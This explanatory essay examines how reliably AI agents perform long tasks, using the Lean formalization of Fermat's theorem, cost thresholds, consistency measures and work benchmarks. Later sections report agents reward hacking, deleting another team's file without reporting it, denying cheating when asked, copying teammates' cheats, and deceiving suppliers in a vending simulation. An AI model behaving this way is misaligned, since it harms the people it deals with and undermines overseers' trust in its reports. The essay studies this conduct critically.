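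Reasoning also let models do far more steps at once. When asked to add up many numbers in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage more than six without reasoning. GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, which few bookkeepers could add up in their heads, and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. GPT-5's result would correspond to about one error per 10,000 steps if its errors were independent and it corrected none of them.

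These models date from 2025 or earlier, and most leading models now reason before answering. A model's tendency to copy its own mistakes is therefore weaker evidence against AI today than it was then. But reasoning did not stop the two models in Zhao's experiments from doing worse on longer inputs. An agent doing ordinary work also can't always ignore what it did earlier. For example, February's accounts start from January's closing balance.

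### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

The best evidence that AI can stay accurate over long projects comes from mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents translated a simplified version of his proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

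Anthropic reports that dozens of agents took 11 days and wrote 13 million lines to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The final proof uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem, called it an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement". According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he also said we learn nothing about mathematics from it, since the theorem was already known to be true.

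If the agents had had a 99.9% chance of getting each of the 29,511 theorems right and no way of catching errors, their chance of getting them all right would have been less than one in a trillion. For even a 50% chance, they would have needed an error rate of about one in 42,600. The agents made many mistakes, but none remained in the finished work.

The first attempts failed. Anthropic says the agents had some early success, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. So the model could do much of the mathematics but could not keep a large project coherent on its own. The effort succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform built by researchers at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory involved, describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. Any agent could look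 at the tree to see what the project still needed, so it didn't have to remember what the others had done.

This fits with what Anthropic found when it studied groups of agents that month. Agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with clear requests and results, but struggle as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy. Prove2Me divided the work into the kind of pieces they handle well. The 11 days therefore measure how long the whole team kept the project on course, and don't show that a single agent could have kept track of it all for that long.

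Newer models seem to need less specialized help. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a repeat by 1,000 agents with general tools and a shared database. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that formalizing the theorem took 30 hours. A larger team can finish sooner because many theorems can be worked on in parallel, which is much less true of a small firm's quarterly accounts.

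### What the checker and the people contributed

Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic. An agent that submitted a flawed proof found out almost immediately and could try again, so most errors delayed the work without damaging the result. Lean caught practically every error in the proofs themselves, far more than the nine in ten in the chain argument.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives a day-by-day account of AI agents working on a proof. The platform they used checked each theorem separately, assuming that the statements it relied on were true. It could not stop the agents from setting themselves false statements to prove, so an agent could build on something that later turned out to be wrong. Other agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone worked on it. On the ninth day, a reviewer found a false statement in one branch of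 the proof. The agents corrected it and finished the whole branch less than three hours later.

The reviewers also made mistakes. On the last morning, an agent approved a false lemma (a minor theorem used to prove a larger one) after arguing that one case would work out. Another agent calculated that case and found a counterexample. About an hour and a half before the end, a colleague objected to a different lemma, and the agent that had approved it rechecked it and realised that it had cancelled a term on the wrong side of an equation. People commonly make mistakes like these, and the team recovered from them as people commonly do, by having somebody else look.

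People contributed very little mathematics. They wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally set priorities, such as finishing an important intermediate result soon. They also chose a goal that a computer could verify, and Anthropic rescued the project by switching to a better platform after the agents had lost their way. After the agents finished, the team recompiled all the theorems outside the platform. Two independent programs then checked the proof, and one of them confirmed that the agents had proved exactly the intended statement.

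People had a larger role in the other big project, the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of finite symmetry, and roughly 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof that the classification is complete, which runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, list 31 human contributors. They gave the agents an initial blueprint that drew on 139 papers and books.

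Human experts also make mistakes over long projects, so an error-free human is the wrong baseline for judging agents. Translating the published arguments exposed many small errors and 34 "noteworthy deviations" from the record that Axiom had to resolve, including a problem in the argument for one important theorem, even though expert mathematicians had worked on this proof for decades. Wiles's first version of the proof also contained a serious gap, which took him a year to repair with the help of his former student Richard Taylor.

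A proof that Lean accepts can still be poor work by other standards. Anthropic asked Claude to assess its own proof of Fermat's theorem, and Claude reported that about two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files repeated another word for word. One basic lemma appeared in over 300 files. Upgrading to a newer version of Lean meant repairing 19% of the proof files individually. The agents had passed the test they were given, but it didn't cover whether the result was easy to read or maintain. A human colleague who expected to maintain these files for years would have had a reason to tidy them up.

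### Office work that a computer can check

The proof projects suggest that agents can complete very long tasks when a computer can easily check each piece and the pieces fit together by clear rules. Some office work nearly meets these conditions, but its checks usually miss more errors than Lean does.

| Work | Automatic check | A mistake it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a ledger | The entries balance and the total matches the bank | A deposit on a digger recorded as a cost |
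| Moving customer records | The number of records and the totals agree | Delivery addresses stored as billing addresses |
| Changing software | The program passes its tests | A fault in a situation that no test covers |
| Advising on a contract | None for the advice itself | A clause that will hurt the client later |

Software is the closest match, because tests run quickly and can show roughly where the agent went wrong. It is also where agents have made some of their fastest progress. A ledger is partly checkable, so the bookkeeper's work could become much longer and more automatic if the firm added checks for mistakes that a bank balance doesn't reveal. For example, the firm could compare every deposit with a list of deposits it expects to get back. Contract advice would benefit less, because checking it requires nearly the same judgement as writing it. Running a business, even a simulated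 one, is also hard to check, because a bad decision may not look bad until weeks later.

An employer can also use Zhao's design to test whether length itself is a problem. The building firm could give an agent January's accounts alone, then give a fresh copy of the agent the whole year's accounts, including the same January. It would need to repeat this with several sets of accounts. If January is less accurate in the longer task, the firm should split the year into months and check each balance before the agent continues. If January is just as accurate but the year still ends up wrong, splitting the work won't help much by itself, and the firm needs to find which errors are getting past its checks.

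## Setting the success rate a job requires

Once the building firm knows which errors get past its checks and what they cost, it can calculate the task's reliability threshold, which is how often an agent has to succeed before using it saves money. METR's time horizon uses a 50% success rate, a convenient point for measuring a curve, but few employers would choose that rate as a standard for their own work. The threshold may be 70% for one task and 99% for another, even if a person would charge the same for both.

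### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a person does a task for $60. An agent's attempt costs $5, and checking it costs $10. If the checker sees that the attempt failed, the person does the task from scratch for the usual $60. But the checker misses one failure in five, and each missed failure later costs the firm L dollars. If the agent's success rate is p, trying it first costs on average

15 + (1 − p) × (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × L).

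The firm saves money if this comes to less than $60, which happens when

p > 1 − 45 / (48 + 0.2L).

The 45 is what the firm saves when the agent succeeds, and 48 + 0.2L is the average extra cost when it fails. OpenAI's GDPval calculation has the same structure but leaves out failures that nobody notices.

When an agent reconciles a supplier's account, a missed error might lead to a $500 overpayment, so the agent pays for itself if it succeeds more than about 70% of the time. When it works out the quantities for a fixed-price bid, a missed error might cost $20,000 once the firm has signed the contract, so it has to succeed about 99% of the time to pay for itself. If a checker caught every failure, a 25% success rate would be enough for either task.

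These figures are based on a person who never makes a costly mistake. If the person makes an unnoticed $20,000 error in 1% of bids, the firm's actual cost per bid rises from $60 to $260, and the success rate the agent needs falls from about 99% to about 94%. At that rate the agent fails on 6% of bids, but the checker catches four-fifths of those failures, so 1.2% of the agent's bids contain an unnoticed error, compared with 1% of the person's.

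When mistakes are this expensive, better checking matters more than the price of the AI. Cutting the agent's $5 fee to nothing would lower the threshold only from 94.2% to 94.1%. In the original comparison, with a person who makes no costly errors, replacing the $10 check with a $30 check that misses only one failure in 20 would let the agent fail on the bid 2.4% of the time instead of 1.1%. On the supplier's account, the better check would make almost no difference, because it would cost about as much as it saved. If the $10 checker also wrongly rejected a tenth of the agent's good work, the threshold for the supplier's account would rise from 70% to 73%.

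The losses behind a single figure for L can also vary widely. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of AI agents misbehaving. It rates 79% of the incidents as causing no real damage or a recoverable loss, and 3.4% as causing irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people may be more likely to post about disasters than about small annoyances. Suppose, though, that the firm's unnoticed failures followed a similar pattern, with 3.4% costing $20,000 and the rest costing $100. The average loss would be $777, almost nine-tenths of it from the rare disasters, and the agent would need a success rate of about 78%. A firm that estimated L from a few months without a disaster would set the required success rate too low.

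### What a 27-hour horizon means at 80% or 99%

The table converts METR's longest published horizon, 27 hours at a 50% success rate, to higher success rates. One column assumes a constant hazard rate, and the other uses METR's type of curve with a slope (β) of 0.8.

| Success rate required | Constant hazard | METR's type of curve, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 70% | 13.9 hours | 9.4 hours |
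| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.8 hours |
| 94% | 2.4 hours | 52 minutes |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 5 minutes |

Every row below the first is an extrapolation, and the slope of 0.8 is only an illustration. With a slope of 0.86, which was typical of the models in METR's original paper, the last column would show 5.4 hours at 80% and 8 minutes at 99%.

If $60 buys an hour of a skilled person's time, the two curves give the agent a success rate of 93% to 97% on such a task. That is comfortably enough for the supplier's account. For the bid, it is below the 99% threshold but close to the 94% threshold that applies if the person makes errors too. So the firm's decision about the bid depends on how often its own staff get bids wrong, which it may never have measured. The calculation also optimistically assumes that the agent does as well on bids as on METR's software tasks.

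METR calculates 80% horizons from its test results, such as the 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But its post on the limits of the method describes the 80% horizon as something of an afterthought and warns that it isn't fully independent of the 50% figure. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit an agent's results on short and long tasks separately. If a new model does better on very long tasks, the curve may flatten, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even though it is no worse at short tasks.

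The 80% horizon also depends on the statistical model used to estimate it. Zhao cites an analysis by Moss, who found that allowing tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty changed the estimate by about a factor of ten. An employer who needs 80% reliability therefore has much weaker evidence than the precision of the figures suggests.

METR says its method can't give a figure for a 99% success rate without a much larger and better benchmark. That benchmark would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, whereas the suite that Nguyen and Fithian analysed has 228 tasks in total. So many are needed because an agent that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing 100 tasks in a row, but only about a 5% chance of passing 300. A perfect score on 100 tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent fails less than 1% of the time.

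Measuring a 99% success rate also requires a test with almost no faulty tasks. If 2% of the tasks had a wrong answer key or impossible instructions, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero. People who write tests make mistakes at about this rate or worse. Later researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a well-known test of AI customer service.

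The METR author thinks some tasks, especially critical ones whose results are hard to check, are worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98%. A firm that does a lot of one kind of work might be able to measure such a rate itself. The building firm could have an agent process 300 old invoices for which the firm already knows the correct treatment. But 300 similar invoices might not include an unusual one that the agent would get wrong, which is why METR wants the tasks to be varied.

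### Succeeding every time

A customer who asks for the same kind of refund in March and in June expects the same treatment. An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent is that consistent, so researchers also measure pass^k, the chance that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed. This is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, but pass^k can only fall as k increases, while pass@k can only rise.

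Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different values of pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. An agent that always succeeds at 80% of its tasks and always fails at the rest has a pass^8 of 80%, while one with an 80% chance on every task has a pass^8 of 17%. The first agent is better for an employer who can find out which tasks it handles, and the second for one who can recognise a good result and is willing to pay for several attempts.

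Real agents fall between failing at random and always failing the same tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites an early τ-bench result in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, succeeded on 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt but on only 25% in all eight of eight attempts, a measure called pass^8. That looks bad for a shop, because three-quarters of the tasks would go wrong at least once. Still, the model must have handled some tasks much more dependably than others, because pass^8 would have been 2% if every attempt at every task had had an independent 61% chance of success.

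METR's data show the same thing for software. Merlet Echavarría measured the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding in all four of four runs. On average, the ordinary horizon was 2.3 to 2.4 times as long. At that ratio, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would have an even chance of passing all four runs on a task of about 11 hours. The β = 0.8 curve would put that length at only 3.4 hours if the runs were independent and tasks of equal length were equally hard.

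In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether reliability is improving along with accuracy. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the 26 τ-bench tasks without known errors and on 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing and work with files. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail at random, and asked the agents how confident they were in their results.

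They calculated twelve measures, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The overall score, which excludes safety, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because more capable models can attempt a task in more ways.

Even with a flat consistency score, the newest of these models could fail much less often than the oldest and do much more useful work, because Rabanser and colleagues deliberately separate consistency from accuracy. A task scores 1 for consistency if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. So a model that used to fail a task every time and now succeeds four times out of five has become less consistent, although most employers would prefer it.

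Some of the separate measures are more informative for an employer than the overall score. Most models handled tool failures well, but many still did worse when the same request was reworded. The building firm's owner won't phrase a request the same way every month, so the firm should test an agent on several wordings of each request.

Confidence ratings could reduce the amount of checking the firm has to do, but the results were mixed. Recent models were better calibrated, meaning that when they reported 80% confidence, they were right closer to 80% of the time. But an agent that succeeds on 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, and its ratings don't show which tasks to check. For that, the agent has to be less confident about the tasks it got wrong. Recent models had generally improved at this on τ-bench, but not noticeably on GAIA, where some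 of the newest had got worse. The firm would therefore be unwise to check only the work an agent is unsure about, unless it has tested the agent's confidence on similar work.

Khanal and colleagues studied how reliability changes with task length. They wrote 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, ranging from under 5 minutes of human work to over two hours. Ten open models attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds, producing 23,392 completed runs. Agents received partial credit for the parts of a task they completed correctly. In software, the average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

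Performance therefore doesn't always fall steeply as tasks get longer, and the document result is encouraging for work like the bookkeeper's. But an average score of about 0.7 is only good enough if somebody can use a document that is partly right. The most capable models also weren't always the most reliable, and their order changed between medium and very long tasks. One of the two scaffolds gave agents a simple memory of what they had done earlier. On long tasks, it lowered some models' scores and didn't clearly improve any, though agents that keep notes may still learn a job over time.

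### Retries and copies

In METR's run data, a second run often failed on the same tasks as the first, so an employer can't rely on rerunning an agent to make up for its failures, even though each run costs little. In Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, all the runs in a set had the same outcome in 83% of sets, compared with an expected 60% or so.

The 60% figure already allows for tasks so short or so long that almost every run has the same result. But it is based on the assumption that all tasks of the same length are equally hard for an agent. The extra agreement therefore probably reflects differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length and doesn't show that one run influences the next.

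This limits how much retries help. Suppose a hypothetical agent always succeeds at 70 of 100 tasks, always fails at 10, and has an even chance on the other 20. Its success rate is 80%, and in a little over 80% of its sets of six runs at a task, all six would have the same result, which is close to METR's figure. If a checker caught every failure and the agent tried each failed task once more, its success rate would rise to 85%, and further attempts could never raise it above 90%. If every attempt had an independent 80% chance of success, the second attempt would have raised the rate to 96%.

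With the costs used earlier, a second attempt and its check cost $15, and a success saves the $60 a person would charge to redo the task. If attempts are independent, the second one saves $48 on average, which is well above its cost. In the example, however, it succeeds only a quarter of the time, so it saves $15 on average and just breaks even. With a checker who misses one failure in five, it would lose money, because each new failure is another chance for an error to get through. An employer should usually let a person take over after the first failure, unless experience shows that retries help with that kind of task.

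Taking a vote among copies of the agent is no better. If three people each get 80% of tasks right and make unrelated mistakes, the majority is right about 90% of the time. A majority of three copies of the agent in the example is still right only 80% of the time, because all three succeed on the same 70 tasks and fail on the same 10, and the vote is right half the time on the other 20, just as a single copy is.

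A human team may share fewer blind spots because its members learned the work in different places. But people share mistakes too, especially if the same manager trained them or the same confusing form misled them. METR's data don't include any human teams. Copies can still usefully review one another's work, as they did in the Fermat project, because spotting a mistake is a different task from avoiding it.

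Shared blind spots can also be easier to correct. When the building firm discovers that the agent always misreads one supplier's credit notes, it can fix the problem for every copy at once by sending those notes to a person. With ten bookkeepers, it might have to discover a different habit for each. The danger is greatest before anyone notices the pattern, when every copy may make the same error hundreds of times.

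### Failures presented as successes

The threshold calculation assumed that the checker misses one failure in five. An agent that cheats can raise that share by making failed work look finished. If the checker missed half the failures, the threshold for the supplier's account would rise from 70% to 84%.

Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent satisfies whoever or whatever is scoring the work without properly doing it. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios use 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team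 was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. The table combines some of the scores with a made-up assumption that one in 20 of a firm's tasks offers a similar opportunity to cheat and that nobody notices when the agent cheats. The last two columns give the average loss per task, which the firm can compare with the $45 it saves each time the agent succeeds.

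| Model | Runs with cheating | Loss per task if a cheat costs $500 | Loss per task if a cheat costs $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | $0.20 | $8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | $1 | $41 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | $2 | $80 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | $13 | $509 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | $16 | $628 |

On these assumptions, a firm could use any of the models for the supplier's account and still save something if mistakes are otherwise rare. For the bid, only GPT-6.2 Astra would save enough to be worthwhile. The choice of model can therefore matter more than a few points of accuracy.

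The scenarios are better evidence of how models compare than of how often any of them would cheat in an office. Gray Swan chose situations where cheating was possible, and nobody knows what share of ordinary tasks are like that. If that share were one in 200 instead of one in 20, all the losses in the table would be a tenth as large. The scores are also imprecise: Faisal reports a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so its rank among close rivals could be due to chance, although the gap between 4% and 50% could not. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and keeps the scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

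Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Telling agents not to cheat helps more, but not enough. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) studied 22 models on another set of security tasks and found cheating in over a third of the passes. Strict instructions reduced cheating considerably, but some models still cheated. Security work rewards finding a way around obstacles, so these rates are probably higher than a bookkeeping firm would see.

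Copies can also fail together by cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated.

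The cheating carried over to new work. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a different problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Catching a cheat did not stop it from spreading. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected it. In a human team, publicly reprimanding a colleague would normally discourage others from copying them. A firm whose agents work from a shared record should therefore delete a rejected cheat before other agents see it, since marking it as rejected may only show them how it works.

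## Judging finished projects

Clients usually judge commissioned work as a whole. In one freelance project, the client wanted three bathroom designs, each shown from at least three angles, along with six furniture layouts for the apartment, a clean copy of its official floor plan, and drawings for the lighting, sockets and floors. Each drawing could look good by itself, but a builder can't use the set if the pictures show the bathroom door on one wall and the floor plan shows it on another.

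A worker who can produce every part of a project may still fail at the whole, because the project also requires keeping the parts consistent and recognising when the work is good enough to send. In early trials for *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) found that checklists often missed such failures. Work could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards, particularly in design, so they had evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the work as a whole.

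### 240 freelance projects

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) from 240 projects that professionals had already finished, most of them for paying clients. The projects come from 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. Together they took over 6,000 hours and cost about $144,000. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few projects of up to 450 hours raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

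An agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the work without asking questions. Three evaluators then compare the agent's work with the professional's. If most of them think the agent's work meets the brief at least as well and that a reasonable client would accept it, the project counts towards the automation rate.

The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when almost every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree 94% of the time. The researchers' own checks are better evidence of accuracy. They audited every pass, and when they judged 50 randomly chosen projects themselves, they found none that the evaluators had wrongly failed.

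The freelancers who supplied most of the projects had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork and specialised in the fields they were hired for. The index therefore compares one AI with a different specialist in each of 23 fields. A median office worker asked to animate a pair of earbuds, arrange a song for given instruments and remodel an engagement ring would presumably fail at nearly all of it. The best agents may already have a wider range of skills than any single human coworker.

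The human side of the comparison also contains no failures, because Mazeika and colleagues kept only projects that the professional had completed successfully. They give no score for a second freelancer working from the same briefs. A second freelancer would surely fall short of the original on some projects, so a typical professional would not meet the 100% standard.

### From 2.5% to 15.8%

The best agent in October 2025 passed six projects. The table adds later results from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, with the number of projects calculated from each rate.

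| Agent | Results from | Projects passed | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 6 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | 10 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Mid-2026 | 15 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mid-2026 | 20 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Mid-2026 | 38 | 15.8% |

Early coverage reported a score of 16.1% for Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that evaluators could judge only 218 of its 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. If it had failed the other 22, its score would have been 14.6%, still well ahead of Opus 4.8. With 240 projects, a score near 16% has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

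Fable 5 was still the newest model ranked on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* in July 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Fable 5.2 came out later and would probably score higher, since the top score had been rising quickly.

Some of the rise came from a better setup. In the original tests, agents that used a desktop had a default limit of one hour per project, and the average attempt cost $2.34. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety was giving each agent up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics chip if it needed one, a desktop with over 30 professional programs, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. It had also added a second agent to criticise the work as a demanding client would, because agents tended to rate their own work too highly. The first agent revises until the critic approves the work or the budget runs out.

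Nobody has published scores for the same model under the oldest and newest setups, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the setup. The setup can't explain all of it. Opus 4.5 scored only about 4%, even though it already had much more time and software than the first agents, according to Brand and Burnham's review for Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026). Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 with the same kind of scaffold. Fable 5's larger budget may have helped, though the Center for AI Safety set it higher mainly because the model costs more per token.

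A 15.8% success rate can also be too low to save money, even when an attempt costs much less than a freelancer. If success doesn't depend on price, trying Fable 5 first saves an average of $100 on a $633 project, before the cost of the attempt and of having someone check it. On the median $200 project, it saves only $32 before those costs, and an attempt can cost up to $150. A client could easily lose money by trying the agent on every project, and would do much better using it only for the kinds of project it usually gets right.

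### Tools, eyesight and endurance

To find out why the 2025 agents failed, Mazeika and colleagues grouped the written comments from about 400 evaluations. They found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 35.7%, damaged or unusable files in 17.6%, and inconsistencies in 14.8%. Some had several of these faults. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes, and in other projects a house changed appearance from one view to the next.

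Better software and a simple check before delivery could prevent many of the damaged files. Poor quality and inconsistency are harder to fix, because an agent has to see or hear a fault before it can correct it. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents that couldn't check their own work, especially in architecture, games and websites, where checking the work means looking at it closely and trying it out. Agents succeeded mostly at sound editing, image generation, report writing and charts made with code.

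The newer models' work looks better but still has some of these problems. For the engagement ring, Fable 5 made a far better 3D model than earlier AIs, although the prongs holding the stone were crude. For the bathroom, GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was a misshapen, untextured block. Someone who looked only at the picture might have accepted the work.

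An AI judge often accepted bad work. The Center for AI Safety built one that could open and inspect the files, and tuned it until its overall pass rate on older models matched the human evaluators'. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could track progress. But a firm that used an AI to approve another AI's work would have paid for many unusable projects.

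The choice of projects also lowers the score. Evaluators had to be able to view every result in a web browser and judge it on the spot, which favoured video, 3D modelling, graphic design and architecture. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects. If writing had made up a fifth of the index and Fable 5 had passed 80% of the writing projects, its score would have been about 29% instead of 15.8%. But they also left out projects that need teamwork or conversations with the client, and including those might have lowered the score.

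GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval but on only 6.3% of RLI projects. The difference in subject matter probably explains much of this gap, since most GDPval products are documents and spreadsheets. The GDPval result is more relevant to the building firm's bookkeeper, while the RLI result would matter more to the person who makes the firm's brochures.

Agents also had weaker tools than many professionals use. Brand and Burnham point out that Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on the Linux desktops in the test. One early scaffold also strongly encouraged agents to make videos with a particular Google model, which often garbled text in the picture. A human designer with the same restrictions would also have done worse.

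Weak endurance seems to explain less. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly on projects that took people longer, which is why it doesn't report time horizons for the RLI. The rates should have fallen if agents failed mainly because they couldn't keep going. Agents can't reliably transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they can finish some digital art and programming in minutes that would take a person hours.

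This doesn't prove that length has no effect on performance, because long and short projects tend to be in different fields. Among animations alone, longer ones might still be harder. The hours may also overstate how much endurance the projects require. The earbud animations took a professional 60 hours, but Brand and Burnham suspect that much of the time on projects like this goes into fiddly details. Closing the quarter's accounts takes fewer hours but involves more decisions that depend on earlier ones.

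### Messy files and colleagues' messages

An RLI brief comes with only the files it needs. Most office workers have to find the right files among hundreds of others, and the training company Mercor built APEX-Agents to test whether AI agents can do this. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* describes how bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers from leading firms spent five to ten days creating each of 33 imaginary workplaces. They filled the workplaces with documents, spreadsheets and messages, then wrote 480 tasks based on this material. In one task, the agent has to decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law, using a folder that also contains papers about another client and other countries' privacy rules.

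The tasks take experts about two hours on average, and around 90% of them call for a written answer rather than a finished file. An AI judge marks each answer against a list of facts, so the format is closer to a difficult open-book exam than to a commissioned project. Answers are also much easier to mark this way than projects in the RLI, where the judge has to notice flaws such as a badly made ring.

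When *APEX-Agents* (2026) came out in January, the best model completed 24.0% of the tasks on the first attempt. By late October, Gemini 4 Argon had reached 82.4% on Mercor's leaderboard. But Mercor had cut the test to 240 tasks in September and clarified them, which raised scores overall. On the newer version alone, the record rose from 68.6%, set by Claude Fable 5.1, to 82.4% in under two months.

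The revision also stopped giving credit for "scattergunning", the term *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) uses for giving several answers to a question with one right answer. Models did this because the old judge checked only whether the right answer appeared somewhere. A banker who sent a client two valuations of the same company, one based on averages and one on medians, would leave the client the difficult work of choosing between them.

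Bennett and colleagues also moved some of the instructions into old emails and spreadsheets, where a new employee would look to learn how the firm usually does things. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93.1% of its runs, but Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15%, even though their instructions mentioned that useful information might be there. Both did substantially better when they searched. An agent that didn't search would miss, for example, a March email in which the building firm's accountant had explained how to lay out the figures.

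The same agent might also check one month and not the next. GPT-6 Astra, the most consistent model in September, completed 56.3% of the tasks in all four attempts. Bennett and colleagues saw models sort through confusing messages successfully in one run and then not search for them in another. A human colleague who had found the accountant's email once would probably remember it.

APEX-Agents tests whether an agent can learn from what colleagues have written, but those colleagues never answer questions, change their minds or set tight deadlines.

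### Running a business

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI on running businesses, has built *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which other parties do respond. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, restocks the machine and sets the prices. Some suppliers try to overcharge it or send something other than what they promised. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

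The results include some of the best evidence for calling AI tireless. Andon Labs found that the most successful models kept using their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of declining performance. Models have also become much better at making money. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515, and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts GPT-6 Sol second with $14,428.

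Those balances are still only about a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The agents have a lot of room to improve, but the comparison doesn't show whether they do better or worse than a median person running the machine, who might earn far less than $63,000.

GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 all earned less when they ran competing machines at the same location than they had alone, and GPT-6 Sol's average balance fell to $10,530. The models didn't collude, but all three deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented past prices to use in negotiations, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments. Since the score is the final bank balance, these tricks can only help. If the building firm's bookkeeper treated subcontractors this way, the firm would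 soon have trouble hiring them.

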